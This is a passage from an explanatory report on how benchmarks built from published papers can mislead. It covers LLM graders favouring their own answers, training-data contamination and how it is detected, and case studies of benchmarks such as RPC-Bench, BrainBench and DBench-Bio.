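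These figures are compatible because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose Birch alone answers 90 questions correctly and Alder alone answers another 10. Birch then grades all 100 without a key, and it picks its own answer on 88 of the 90 and on 8 of the 10. Its preference for itself is legitimate in 88 of those 96 cases, or 92%. Yet Alder gets credit for only 4 questions instead of 10.

However, a high harmful rate does not prove that the grader favours answers because they are its own. If Birch treats the claim that heat kills the root fungus as true, it will mark that answer as correct whichever model gives it.

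Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this possibility by swapping the answers. They took questions on which the grader's own answer was the worse of two and replaced it with an equally unsuccessful answer from a different model. The difference between the two results is the part that depends on the answer being the grader's own:

self-preference = P(chooses its own worse answer) − P(chooses another model's worse answer)

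On a reading-comprehension test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model assigned its own wrong answers a 30% chance of being the better answer, compared with 36.5% for other models' wrong answers. By this measure, it was slightly biased against its own answers.

The results were different on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests to a chatbot, where three other models had decided which answer was better:

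| Grader | Chooses its own worse answer | Self-preference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 50% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38% | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 25% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22% | +11.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44% | +22.9 |

The smallest model was close to guessing. The larger Qwen models chose their own worse answer less often, but self-preference accounted for a larger share of those choices. Noise from weak graders therefore explains only part of the problem.

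When Roytburg and colleagues repeated earlier experiments, they found that only about half of the original results remained statistically significant. They also report a figure of 89.6%, which is hard to use because they describe it inconsistently. In the introduction, they give it as the share of self-preference that the grader's uncertainty explains, but in the abstract they seem to apply it to the results that remained significant.

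The swap is the better guide to whether a ranking is fair. If Birch accepts the wrong answer about dead fungus whichever model gives it, every model that makes the mistake gets undeserved points, including Birch. The corrected measure leaves those points out and counts only the extra credit that Birch gives itself. The uncorrected rate still matters for the absolute scores.

This distinction may also explain a disagreement about reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that graders chose their own wrong answers less often if they wrote out a long chain of reasoning first. After applying their correction, Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence that reasoning helped. Both findings can be true if reasoning makes a grader better at spotting wrong answers, whoever wrote them.

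Most of the graders in these two studies are now old, and neither study included questions about published papers. Self-preference may well differ in current models, but the distinction between a grader that is wrong and one that favours its own answers still applies to them.

### Models trained on the grader's answers

Excluding the grader from the comparison can still leave models that resemble it. Developers often train one model on text generated by another because this is cheaper than paying people to write it. Li and colleagues found that graders favour models trained on data from the grader or its family, an effect they named preference leakage in 2025.

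Suppose Cedar's developer trained it on 50,000 of Birch's answers. Cedar may have picked up Birch's way of organising an explanation, its common phrases and some of its mistakes. If Birch then grades Alder and Cedar, it may favour Cedar, even though Birch and Cedar come from different companies. The team would have no reason to suspect this unless Cedar's developer had disclosed the source of the training data.

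Part of this effect can arise without a preference for a familiar style. Goel and colleagues found that graders also favour models that share their mistakes. Training on a grader's answers is an obvious way for a model to acquire those mistakes. Belonging to the grader's family does not guarantee an advantage, though. In the translation study by Xu and colleagues, Gemini did not favour its relative Gemma, although the effects of writing and judging seemed to compound for at least one model.

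### When a reference answer solves the problem

Exact matching removes self-preference because the program compares only letters or numbers, regardless of which model wrote the answer. It can still mark a correct answer wrong because of its format, for instance when the answer key has "30%" and the model writes "0.3".

As a compromise, many benchmarks with free-form answers have a grader model compare each response with a reference answer. Humanity's Last Exam instructs its grader, o3-mini, to judge only whether the two match, without solving the problem or arguing for a different answer. This removes most of the opportunity for bias. If the reference answer is 170 and Birch answered 175, Birch has little room as the grader to mark its own answer correct.

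The same opportunity arises when it is debatable whether two answers match. Suppose the reference answer to the tomato question is "the warm plant passes less sugar to the fungus". The response "the fungus receives less carbon from its host" clearly deserves the point. The response "the plant stops feeding the fungus" deserves it less clearly, because the botanists found only a reduction.

The possible gain is limited by how often such cases arise:

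gain from self-preference = (share of debatable answers) × (extra acceptance of the grader's own)

If 5% of each model's answers are debatable, and Birch accepts 70% of its own debatable answers but 50% of other models', it gains 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 percentage point, over them. This is small but enough to matter between two nearly tied models. The calculation assumes that the grader follows its instructions and uses the reference answer even when its own would differ.

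A reference answer doesn't correct errors in the key or change how the builders selected the questions. It can also introduce bias if the question writer wrote it, because a response phrased the same way will look like a closer match.

**Rubrics leave more room for judgement than reference answers do.** *FrontierScience* uses GPT-5 to grade both its olympiad problems and its research tasks. For the olympiad problems, GPT-5 checks whether a number, expression or short phrase is equivalent to the reference answer. For the research tasks, it awards up to 10 points using a rubric written by an expert, and a response with at least 7 points counts as a success.

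Some items on those lists are close to factual, such as whether the response contains a particular equation. Others require judging the quality of an explanation. In one chemistry task, a response earns a full point for correctly explaining why an older method offers little control, and half a point for mentioning the method's limits without focusing on the right one.

The pass mark can turn a small grading bias into a large change in a model's score. Suppose 8% of a model's responses deserve 6.5 points, just below the pass mark. If the grader gives each of them half a point too much, they all pass, and the model's score rises by 8 percentage points.

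The *FrontierScience* guidelines say that marks from models did not differ meaningfully from marks from people. That is useful evidence that the grading works overall, but an average could hide a small bonus for one model family. On the research tasks, GPT-5 unexpectedly scored higher than the newer GPT-5.1 and tied with GPT-5.2 at 25%. Self-preference could have contributed, because GPT-5 graded its own work, but so could chance, because there were only 60 tasks.

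## How published papers enter training data and how the overlap is found

Papers are a substantial part of the training data for at least some language models. Developers try to keep benchmark questions out of that data, but they have little reason to remove the papers, and their usual filters detect copied wording. A model can therefore pass every standard contamination check even if its training data included the findings that the benchmark's questions cover.

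It is harder to say how much this raises scores. In controlled experiments, adding test questions to the training data has raised scores by anywhere from 0 to more than 50 points. Nearly all of those experiments used mathematics, coding, logic or general-knowledge questions, so they provide only indirect evidence about benchmarks made from papers.

### The routes from a paper to a model

The strongest evidence comes from the few developers that publish their training data, such as the Allen Institute for AI, which makes the Olmo models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the main training mix has 5.93 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). Of these, 13.6% come from 83.8 million academic PDFs, 0.9% from a separate collection of papers from the preprint server arXiv, and 76% from web pages.

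The arXiv collection stops in April 2023, but the PDF and web crawls run to the end of 2024. The botanists posted the tomato paper in March 2024, too late for the arXiv collection. The PDF crawler could still have found it, and the web crawl could have picked up its abstract or the gardening magazine's story.

A paper can be online without entering the training data. The institute's crawler follows websites' instructions and does not bypass paywalls. It collected 238 million PDFs, and filters reduced these to 108 million by removing near-copies, documents in other languages, documents with private information and documents that were more than 30% tables. The table filter could remove a paper full of measurements but keep a news story about it.

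Other papers enter the training data several times. The training mix has about 2.4 times as much arXiv text as the pool it came from, so the average arXiv paper appears more than twice. Some of those papers probably appear again as PDFs. The developers also used 1.2 million of the better PDFs in a shorter training stage after the main one.

Earlier training sets also contained papers. *Dolma* (2024), a three-trillion-token corpus built to train the first Olmo models, includes text from academic PDFs. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) examined ten large collections, two of which consisted entirely of academic papers, with 11.2 million and 8.2 million documents. In RedPajama, a general collection, more than 12% of the material came from arXiv, apparently measured by amount of text.

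Published findings also enter training data through books. The longest document that Elazar and colleagues found in RedPajama was an encyclopedia of the social and behavioural sciences, with 28 million tokens. A model trained on a reference work like this can learn a finding without training on the original paper.

Researchers can learn little about paywalled journals from open collections. A developer that licenses a publisher's archive could train on millions of papers that Olmo's crawler never reached, and outsiders could not check which ones.

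A finding also spreads through abstracts, reviews, news stories and later papers that cite it. A review might summarize the tomato paper in one sentence, "heat cuts the sugar that the plant sends its fungus". Software that removes duplicate documents would miss this semantic duplicate, which repeats the finding in different words. Elazar and colleagues counted documents and websites, so their figures don't measure how often a single result is restated.

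### Training questions that resemble the benchmark

Developers also have language models turn documents into questions and answers for training. Three such sets made up about 14% of the 100 billion tokens in Olmo 3's second training stage. GPT-4o mini produced one by rewriting discussions from academic forums on Reddit as multiple-choice questions. A Qwen model produced another by writing reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages. The third came from web pages.

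In one trial, developers trained one model on a mix of Reddit questions and web text and another on web text alone. The first scored 3 points higher on MMLU, but the trial does not show how much of the gain came from learning facts and how much from practice with the question format.

None of the three sets came from papers, but a developer could easily apply the same method to papers, which is almost exactly what the imaginary benchmark team does. Suppose Cedar's developer has Birch write five questions about each of a million open-access papers, including the tomato paper. One of the five questions about the tomato paper will probably be why the fungus stops helping at 28 °C. Cedar would then be trained on a near-copy of the benchmark question, even though nobody leaked the benchmark.

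Contamination and circularity can also combine here. If Birch misreads the paper the same way both times, Cedar learns the wrong answer in training and gets a point for repeating it on the test.

### What developers disclose

Developers of the leading closed models say more about how they filter out benchmark questions than about what they train on. Elazar and colleagues noted in 2023 that the developers of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 had disclosed little about the sources, size or contents of the models' training data.

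*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) lists the filtering methods that developers disclosed for nine models, the latest being Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. Every method that a developer named compares strings of text. The Gemini 2.5 report also mentions a filter based on meaning but does not describe it. For newer models, developers often disclose nothing about filtering or refer readers to an older document.

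Even with a full description of a filter, an outsider could not tell whether a particular paper was in the training data. For closed models, the stated training cutoff is often the only clue, and it can at best rule out papers published later.

### Matching strings of words

The standard filter checks whether any run of words of a set length in a benchmark question also appears in the training data. If one does, the developer can remove the training document or mark the question as contaminated. GPT-3's developers used runs of 13 words, and GPT-4's used strings of 50 characters, which is about nine words of ordinary English.

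Birch's tomato question begins, "A root fungus raises phosphorus uptake in tomato seedlings at 18 °C but not at 28 °C." If the paper's abstract says that the fungus "raised phosphorus uptake in tomato seedlings at 18 °C but not at 28 °C", the two sentences share 13 words in a row, and a 13-word filter catches the overlap. If the abstract also has "by 30%" after "uptake", the longest shared run drops to 11 words, or about 45 characters, and both filters miss it.

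Searching for shorter runs of matching words would catch more rewording, but it would also flag stock phrases unrelated to the question. Even a long match can mean little if the document contains the question's wording but not the answer.

A more basic limitation for benchmarks made from papers is that the filter is designed to remove only copies of the questions. A developer that also wanted to remove source contamination would have to delete the papers and everything that reports their findings, which would make the model worse at science.

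### Matching meaning

An embedding search can find overlap in different words. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions. The search compares the vector for a benchmark question, **a**, with the vector for a piece of training text, **b**:

cosine similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

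The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. This comparison could connect Birch's question with the gardening magazine's line about tomatoes and their fungal partner.

A high similarity score does not prove duplication. When Spiesberger and colleagues compared programming problems with training text, less than 1% of pairs with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates, compared with 60% to 85% of pairs above 0.8. A person or another model therefore has to read the closest matches and decide which are duplicates.

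The search can also miss a finding that takes up one sentence of a long passage, since the vector represents the whole passage. It requires a lot of computation, too. The team took about two days on eight high-end chips to process 260 gigabytes of text, which included only 1% of Olmo 3's main training data.

### Testing a model without its training data

Both kinds of search need the training data. For closed models, researchers instead test whether a text looks familiar to the model. One method gives the model a text and records the probability it assigned to each word before seeing it:

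average surprise = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*

Here *p*₁ is the probability of the first word, *p*₂ is the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Unusually low surprise suggests that the model trained on the text.

It is hard to know what counts as unusually low, because clichés and simple sentences are predictable even when they are new. Comparing the text with a reworded version helps, but the rewording may be less natural and therefore harder to predict. The test also misses most source contamination. If Alder learned about the fungus from the magazine, Birch's exact wording could still be hard for it to predict.

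One way to test for contamination is to remove part of a question and ask the model to fill it in. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) tested six models this way on 513 MMLU questions, either blanking out a word in the question or hiding one of the wrong options. On average across the models, this flagged 72.5% of the questions as contaminated. A web search for the same questions, which counted a match only if it included both overlapping text and the correct answer, flagged only 13.8%.

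The higher figure is not credible as a contamination rate. The researchers treated a correct guess as almost impossible, as though every word in the vocabulary were equally likely. But anyone who knows some biology could fill the gap in "a root fungus raises ___ uptake in tomato seedlings". DeepSeek-R1's results also suggest a technical fault, since it filled in no blank exactly and scored only 29% on a sample of ordinary four-option questions.

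The web search looked only at short extracts from the top five results, which may differ greatly from what the models trained on. Neither figure measures how much any model's score rose. Reddy and Karmakar estimate a gain of 4 points, but they calculated it by multiplying accuracy, the flagging rate and a fixed factor of 0.4.

### Semantic duplicates in the Olmo 3 data

Spiesberger and colleagues ran the most thorough search for semantic duplicates, though it covered coding and reasoning tests rather than questions made from papers. They counted a training problem as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test problem.

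One search for duplicates covered a 1% sample of Olmo 3's main training data and all the data used to turn the base model into an assistant. An embedding search found the closest matches, Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each was a duplicate, and Gemini 3 Pro checked the pairs Flash had accepted.

The search found duplicates for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming-contest tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. One MBPP exercise is to compute the volume of a sphere, and its match was a few lines of code in another programming language. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs, the two problems looked different but had the same underlying algorithm.

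False matches may have inflated the MBPP result. In a check against human labels, Gemini 3 Flash wrongly accepted about 5% of unrelated MBPP pairs as duplicates. It judged 100 candidates per problem from each data set, so errors at that rate would give over 99% of problems at least one false duplicate. The second check should have removed many of these, but the paper gives no error rate for it. The stronger evidence is that 90% of the problems had a duplicate even when the team looked only at the closest match, a share that errors alone could not produce.

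The CodeForces figure is more likely to be too low than too high. Gemini 3 Flash accepted none of the unrelated pairs in the human-labelled sample, but it missed 30% of the pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem.

The team then ran published filters on the duplicate pairs:

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character strings | 6.5% | 0.3% |
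| GPT-3's 13-word runs | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

No single method removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the Olmo team had already filtered some of this data and may have removed the easiest matches. But at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic test, still appeared word for word in data for a late training stage. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

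Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether training on duplicates of benchmark questions raises scores, mainly using MuSR, in which a model reads a murder mystery and names the culprit. They rewrote half the mysteries, keeping the logic but changing the story, and trained Olmo 3 on the new versions. Its accuracy rose from 66% to about 86%, both on the mysteries they had rewritten and on the half they had held out. Training on exact copies raised accuracy by about as much.

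The gain was smaller on MBPP. Alternative solutions raised accuracy by 9 points on the exercises the team had copied and by 7 on the others. On ZebraLogic, reworded puzzles barely helped, and one combination of changes lowered accuracy by nearly 9 points.

A second experiment used a more realistic amount of duplication. From the MBPP search, the researchers estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test problem. They therefore put four new versions of each of 125 mysteries into a training set of 10,000 ordinary examples. These are the results on the held-out mysteries after ten passes through the data:

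| Model | Without duplicates | With duplicates | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 11.4 |

Calling the rate "realistic" is generous, because it comes from simple Python exercises, which are common online, while the Olmo 3 data that the team searched contained nothing like a MuSR mystery. The researchers also duplicated 125 mysteries at once, so one training example in twenty was a mystery. Olmo 3 showed no gain on held-out mysteries after five passes, and more than half of the later gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse.

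Duplication also may not have caused the gain on the held-out mysteries, because the training data contained no versions of them. The models may instead have become better at this type of puzzle. As a control, the team trained Olmo 3 on the most similar ordinary text. This did not help, but the text was not very similar. Training on entirely new mysteries of the same type would be a better comparison.

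If practice is the explanation, a model trained on many questions made from papers could also get better at answering such questions in general, including those about papers that were not in its training data.

### Why contamination often does little

OpenAI concluded in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that "contamination overall has very little effect on the reported results". Developers commonly reach such conclusions by comparing a model's score on the questions their contamination filter did not flag with its score on the whole benchmark. If the two scores are close, contamination seems to have had little effect.

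This comparison depends heavily on the filter. Suppose 600 of 1,000 equally hard questions have semantic duplicates in the training data, and a model scores 80% on those and 60% on the rest. Its overall score is 72%, which is 12 points too high. If the filter finds only 30 of the 600, the supposedly clean subset still has 570 contaminated questions. The model scores 71.8% on it, so the apparent effect of contamination is only 0.2 points.

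Other developers have reported larger effects. Llama 3's developers estimated gains of up to 8 points on one test of common sense and 14 on another, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025).

Bordt and colleagues provide better evidence that contamination can be harmless. They trained small models from scratch and inserted exact copies of questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks at random points in the training data. They held out other questions from the same benchmarks for comparison.

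| Copies of each question | Accuracy with 124 million parameters | Accuracy with 1.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 52% |
| 4 | 48% | 68% |
| 12 | 57% | 82% |
| 144 | 96% | 95% |

The researchers trained these models on about 20 tokens per parameter, following an influential rule for getting the most from a fixed computing budget. Many developers now use far more tokens per parameter. When the researchers trained the smallest model on 15 times as much text as the rule suggests, including 12 copies of each question no longer made a detectable difference.

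The reason is forgetting, which the researchers observed in another run where they inserted all the copies early and then continued with new text. The advantage gradually disappeared, even for questions that the model had seen 144 times. They also added four copies of several benchmarks partway through the training of OLMo-7B, an earlier Olmo model. Its accuracy rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain was gone after 13% of the remaining training.

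Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step. Whatever an example contributed directly to the parameters shrinks along with them. After *T* more steps, the share that remains is:

remaining share = (1 − *γ*₁*λ*) × (1 − *γ*₂*λ*) × … × (1 − *γ*ₜ*λ*)

Here *λ* is the strength of the decay, each *γ* is the learning rate at one step, and the last factor belongs to step *T*. If *γ* is 0.0003 throughout and *λ* is 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of the contribution, and about 5% is left after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot faster than this formula predicts. Bordt and colleagues estimate that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the individual examples from the first 40% of its training.

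Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, studied questions that require a model to write out the answer. They trained models of up to 344 million parameters on data with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test. Up to 10 copies made almost no difference to the scores, but the scores jumped at around 100 copies.

The improvement came entirely from memorisation. In tests with up to 316 copies, the models' scores fell to about zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Long answers were harder to reproduce than short ones, because one wrong word could cause the model to get the rest wrong. Making the models choose their words more randomly also removed most of the improvement.

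These models were far too small to solve competition mathematics, so they had little ability for the copies to improve. A larger model might learn a method from the same text and apply it to a reworded problem.

The study also found that a single copy of the test in the training data made its text much more predictable to most of the models but did not raise their scores. A detection method based on word probabilities could therefore correctly flag contamination that had no effect on the results.

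### What decides the size of the effect

Differences in repetition, model size, timing and wording explain much of the apparent conflict between these studies.

Benchmark scores rise more when the training data contains more copies of each question, and larger models gain more from the same number of copies. When Bordt and colleagues trained models on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies of each question added 5 points to the smallest model's score and 20 to the largest's. Training on more new text reduces the gain. Current models have more parameters and train on more text, so experiments this small can't establish the net effect for a leading model.

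Timing matters because models forget earlier text as they train on later text. Spiesberger and colleagues added their duplicates at the end of training, when the models had no chance to forget them. Bordt and colleagues found that early copies had the least effect, and that copies spread evenly through training had more effect than those clustered near the end.

The effect of wording is less settled. In the small models of Schaeffer and colleagues, any gains from training on exact copies disappeared after rewording. For Olmo 3, in the realistic experiment, varied versions helped with the held-out mysteries and exact copies did not, but the difference could be chance. For the Qwen models, exact copies helped about as much as varied versions by the end.

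Applied to papers, these results suggest that a model is more likely to retain a famous finding than an obscure one. An obscure paper may appear once, early in training, and have no effect on a benchmark score. A famous finding appears throughout training in different words, in the preprint, the journal version, reviews, textbooks and hundreds of citing papers. Benchmarks built from highly cited papers or review articles should therefore have more source contamination than those built from a random sample of papers, but none of these experiments tested that directly.

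### Removing a subject before training

The clearest causal evidence about scientific text comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a safety project that aimed to stop models from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on all the data and some on data without documents about such biology.

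The strictest filter removed any document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. A milder version applied the same rule in that stage, but in the final stage it had a model review the flagged documents and removed fewer of them.

The researchers tested the models on four-option questions about the filtered topics. In the original set, always choosing the longest option scored 46%, so they removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, the researchers compared how probable each answer was on its own, without showing the models the options together.

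| Training data | Options shown together | Answers rated separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strict filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Milder filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Removing the documents lowered scores by 8 to 9 points in the first test and 10 to 12 in the second, where the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. Their general knowledge changed little. The filtered models still beat guessing when given the options together, perhaps by using related biology or remaining clues.

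The project also included a benchmark of 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The models answered the questions with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well with the abstract, which suggests that the filter had removed knowledge without impairing their ability to understand the questions.

These results show that scientific text in the training data can raise closed-book scores on related questions. They do not show how much a single paper contributes, because the filter removed whole topics, including any textbooks, web pages and reviews that used the listed terms. To measure source contamination in a benchmark, researchers would need to train two otherwise identical models, one with the benchmark's source papers and one without. A third model, trained without the papers or any text that reports their findings,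 would show how much of the effect comes from semantic duplicates.

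## What a score on questions from known papers can show

Training on a benchmark's source papers can raise a model's score, but the higher score is misleading only if the builders say it measures something other than knowledge of those papers. Builders usually claim that a model knows published science, that it can understand a paper placed in front of it, or that it can predict a result it has never seen. Having trained on the papers doesn't undermine the claim about knowledge, but it weakens the claim about comprehension and invalidates the claim about prediction.

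| Claim | The paper was in the training data | The question and answer were in the training data | A web search finds the paper during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The model learned the finding in the normal way | The model may recall the question without knowing the finding | The score shows what the model can look up |
| Comprehension | Recall may replace reading | Recall may replace reading | Little changes, since the model already has the paper |
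| Prediction | The model may already know the result | The model may already know the result | The model can read the result |

The tomato question, as Birch wrote it, is suited to testing knowledge. To test comprehension, the team would supply the paper along with the question. To test prediction, it would have to rewrite the question, because the current version reveals that the fungus stops helping at 28 °C. The new version would describe the planned experiment and ask what will happen to phosphorus uptake at each temperature.

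### Knowledge of published findings

Item contamination is the main danger for a claim about knowledge. A later model trained on the posted benchmark might associate the question's wording with "less sugar" but be unable to use the fact anywhere else.

Rewording the questions is a simple check for recall of the original wording. For example, the team could ask what a grower should add to hot soil to make the fungus useful again. Suppose a model released after the benchmark scores 80% on the original questions and 65% on the reworded ones. Some of that drop may occur because the new wording is harder, so the team also needs to test a model that finished training before the benchmark existed. If that model falls from 70% to 65%, recall of the original wording probably accounts for about 10 of the 15 points the newer model lost.

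Uneven exposure to papers can also make a model's knowledge score misleading. Suppose half the papers in plant science are open-access, and a model knows 80% of the findings in those and 40% of the findings in paywalled papers. It then knows 60% of the field. But if 90% of the benchmark's papers are open-access, because those are the ones the builders could legally copy, the model will score 76%. That score is a fair measure of how well it knows the benchmark's papers, but it overstates the model's knowledge of plant science by 16 percentage points.

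### Reading a paper the model may already know

When the builders supply the paper, a model can answer by reading it or by remembering it. Suppose Alder answers 85% of questions correctly with the papers and 60% without them. Its reading ability could be anywhere from 25%, if reading helps only where memory fails, to 85%, if it could also have found every remembered answer in the text. If reading and recall succeed independently, the calculation is:

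reading ability = (score with paper − score without paper) / (1 − score without paper)

That gives 0.25/0.40, or about 63%. On new papers, where Alder might get only 20% right without the text, it would score 70% with the same reading ability. Someone who wants help with this month's papers would therefore get less accurate answers than the 85% suggests.

*RPC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models understand computer science papers. Its questions come from OpenReview, a website that publishes referees' comments and authors' replies. GPT-4o split the exchanges into single comments with their replies, and GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote these as questions and answers. Human annotators checked the validation and test questions and supplied 66% of the final answers, but only 19% of the final questions. The test set has 2,787 questions on 200 papers from 2024. GPT-5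 scored highest, with 68.2 out of 100 on a measure that combines correctness and completeness.

The builders acknowledge that models may have trained on these papers. They argue that memory is not the main driver of the scores, because newer models would then improve steadily, and they do not:

| Older model | Score | Newer model | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.2 | GPT-5.2 | 65.4 | −2.8 |
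| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6 | +6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.8 | Gemini 3 Pro | 61.5 | +0.7 |
| GLM-4.5 | 59.2 | GLM-4.7 | 53.0 | −6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.9 | +0.6 |

A newer model doesn't necessarily remember the papers better than an older one. It has that advantage only if the older model didn't learn about them in training, and all ten models came out in 2025, after the papers were public. Most of the papers also had at least 50 citations, which gave the older models many other chances to learn about them. A newer model may even remember less about a given paper, since Bordt and colleagues found that models forget individual examples as they train on more text.

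The argument is also too broad. Newer models should be better readers too, so the same reasoning would rule out comprehension as a cause of the scores. Something else evidently affected them, and it may be answer length, because longer answers have more chances to cover what the answer key requires. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers averaged 3,925 characters, compared with 2,110 for Claude Sonnet 4.

The same study has better evidence that the models were not answering from memory. Chen and colleagues also gave them the papers as page images, which are harder to read than plain text. GPT-5's score fell from 68.2 to 57.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 60.8 to 47.0 and Qwen3's from 56.3 to 20.2. A model that answered from memory would have lost little. Some of the drop came from cutting the papers off after 15 pages, but that too would lower a model's score only if it was using the text.

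Qwen3's result suggests that memory alone was worth at most about 20 points, if the version that reads images has memorized the papers as well as the text version has. Memory could account for many more points of GPT-5's 57.1.

Practice with the question format seems to have helped little. The researchers trained a small Qwen model and a small Llama model on the benchmark's training questions, which come from papers published up to 2021. Both models learned to answer more concisely, but their combined scores for correctness and completeness barely changed (35.3 to 35.2 for Qwen, 32.7 to 32.4 for Llama).

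For their main safeguards, the builders used the newest papers for testing, reworded the public exchanges and ran every model under the same conditions. Rewording makes it harder to recall a referee's exact comment. It doesn't stop a model from remembering the authors' reply, and identical conditions don't give models identical training data. Asking the same questions without the papers would be a more direct test. (GPT-5's first place also needs some caution, because GPT-5 and Gemini 3 agreed best with human judges and so became the graders.)

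The team could also edit the tomato paper so that adding phosphate restores the benefit and adding sugar does nothing. A model that reads the edited version should change its explanation. If it still answers "less sugar", it is probably relying on memory of the original paper or on general knowledge about root fungi.

### BrainBench and the prediction of results

A claim about prediction needs stronger protection against contamination, because a model that already knows the result isn't predicting it. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) describe an early attempt to test prediction, called BrainBench, in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. They took abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023, and neuroscientists wrote 200 altered versions that changed the result but not the background or methods. In a tomato version of the test,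 one abstract would report that adding sugar restores the fungus's benefit, and the other would report that it does not.

Human experts picked the version they thought was genuine. For the models, the researchers calculated each version's perplexity and counted the less surprising version as the model's choice. The models averaged 81.4% and the 171 experts averaged 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Experts who rated themselves in the top fifth for knowledge of an item's subject scored only 66.2%. Results were similar on another 100 pairs, which GPT-4 wrote.

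Luo and colleagues checked for memorisation by comparing each passage's perplexity with how much an ordinary compression program could shrink it. A model has probably memorised a passage if it predicts the text easily even though the text is hard to compress. They found this pattern in the Gettysburg Address but not in the BrainBench abstracts.

However, the check could not show whether a model had trained on a scientific paper. For the models whose training data the researchers knew, it gave much the same results for articles in that data as for articles outside it. The researchers suggest that models store papers as general patterns instead of memorising them. That may be right, but it would also make a clean result for BrainBench very weak evidence that a model had not trained on the papers.

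Even slight exposure to a paper during training could decide a model's choice on BrainBench, though it would be harmless on an ordinary exam. The model gets the point if the original wording is a little less surprising to it than the altered wording, so it doesn't have to recall the finding. Schaeffer and colleagues found that, for small models, a single copy of a text in the training data can be enough to make the text more predictable.

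The researchers also found that models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones. This is weak evidence against contamination, since a preprint can appear many months before the journal version. They got much stronger evidence by training a small model from scratch on neuroscience literature, leaving out preprints and the BrainBench papers. It still beat the experts, so a model can beat people at this task without having seen the test papers, although exposure could still have raised the larger models' scores.

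The task may not measure prediction. Scientists write abstracts after they know their results, and the background often leads up to the finding. If the tomato abstract opened by explaining that root fungi depend on sugar from the plant, a reader could guess the result. When the researchers showed models only the sentences containing the altered result, the models did much worse, so they were using the rest of the abstract. They could have been reasoning from the methods or picking up on how the study was framed. The experts saw the same text, but they may have been less sensitive to such clues.

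The later paper *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed scientific text also did very well on BrainBench, so a high score evidently doesn't require reading anything like the way people do. The result fits the view that models learn statistical patterns linking methods and findings, but it doesn't show whether those patterns would help a scientist choose an experiment.

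BrainBench is also old enough that models released today have probably trained on many of its abstracts, which date from 2023. A high score from a current model would no longer support the claim that it can predict results.

### A monthly test of new biology

DBench-Bio avoids that kind of ageing by adding new questions every month. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was built from abstracts in leading journals across 12 areas of biology. The first two editions, for December 2025 and January 2026, have 4,231 and 3,791 questions respectively.

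DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote one question and answer for each abstract and rated the drafts for relevance, clarity and whether they covered the main finding. It and ten other models then answered the questions, and it graded all the answers, including its own, from 1 to 5. Three biologists checked a sample of 200 question-and-answer pairs, and the builders concluded that the model's ratings were an acceptable substitute for the biologists' ratings.

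The builders describe all the models' scores as low. GPT-5 models led in nearly every area, so DeepSeek's three roles may have raised its score, but not enough to put it on top. Models that reasoned before answering got over 90% on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro but did poorly here. GPT-5 mini did not improve significantly when it could search earlier papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. A version that alternated between reasoning and searching did better.

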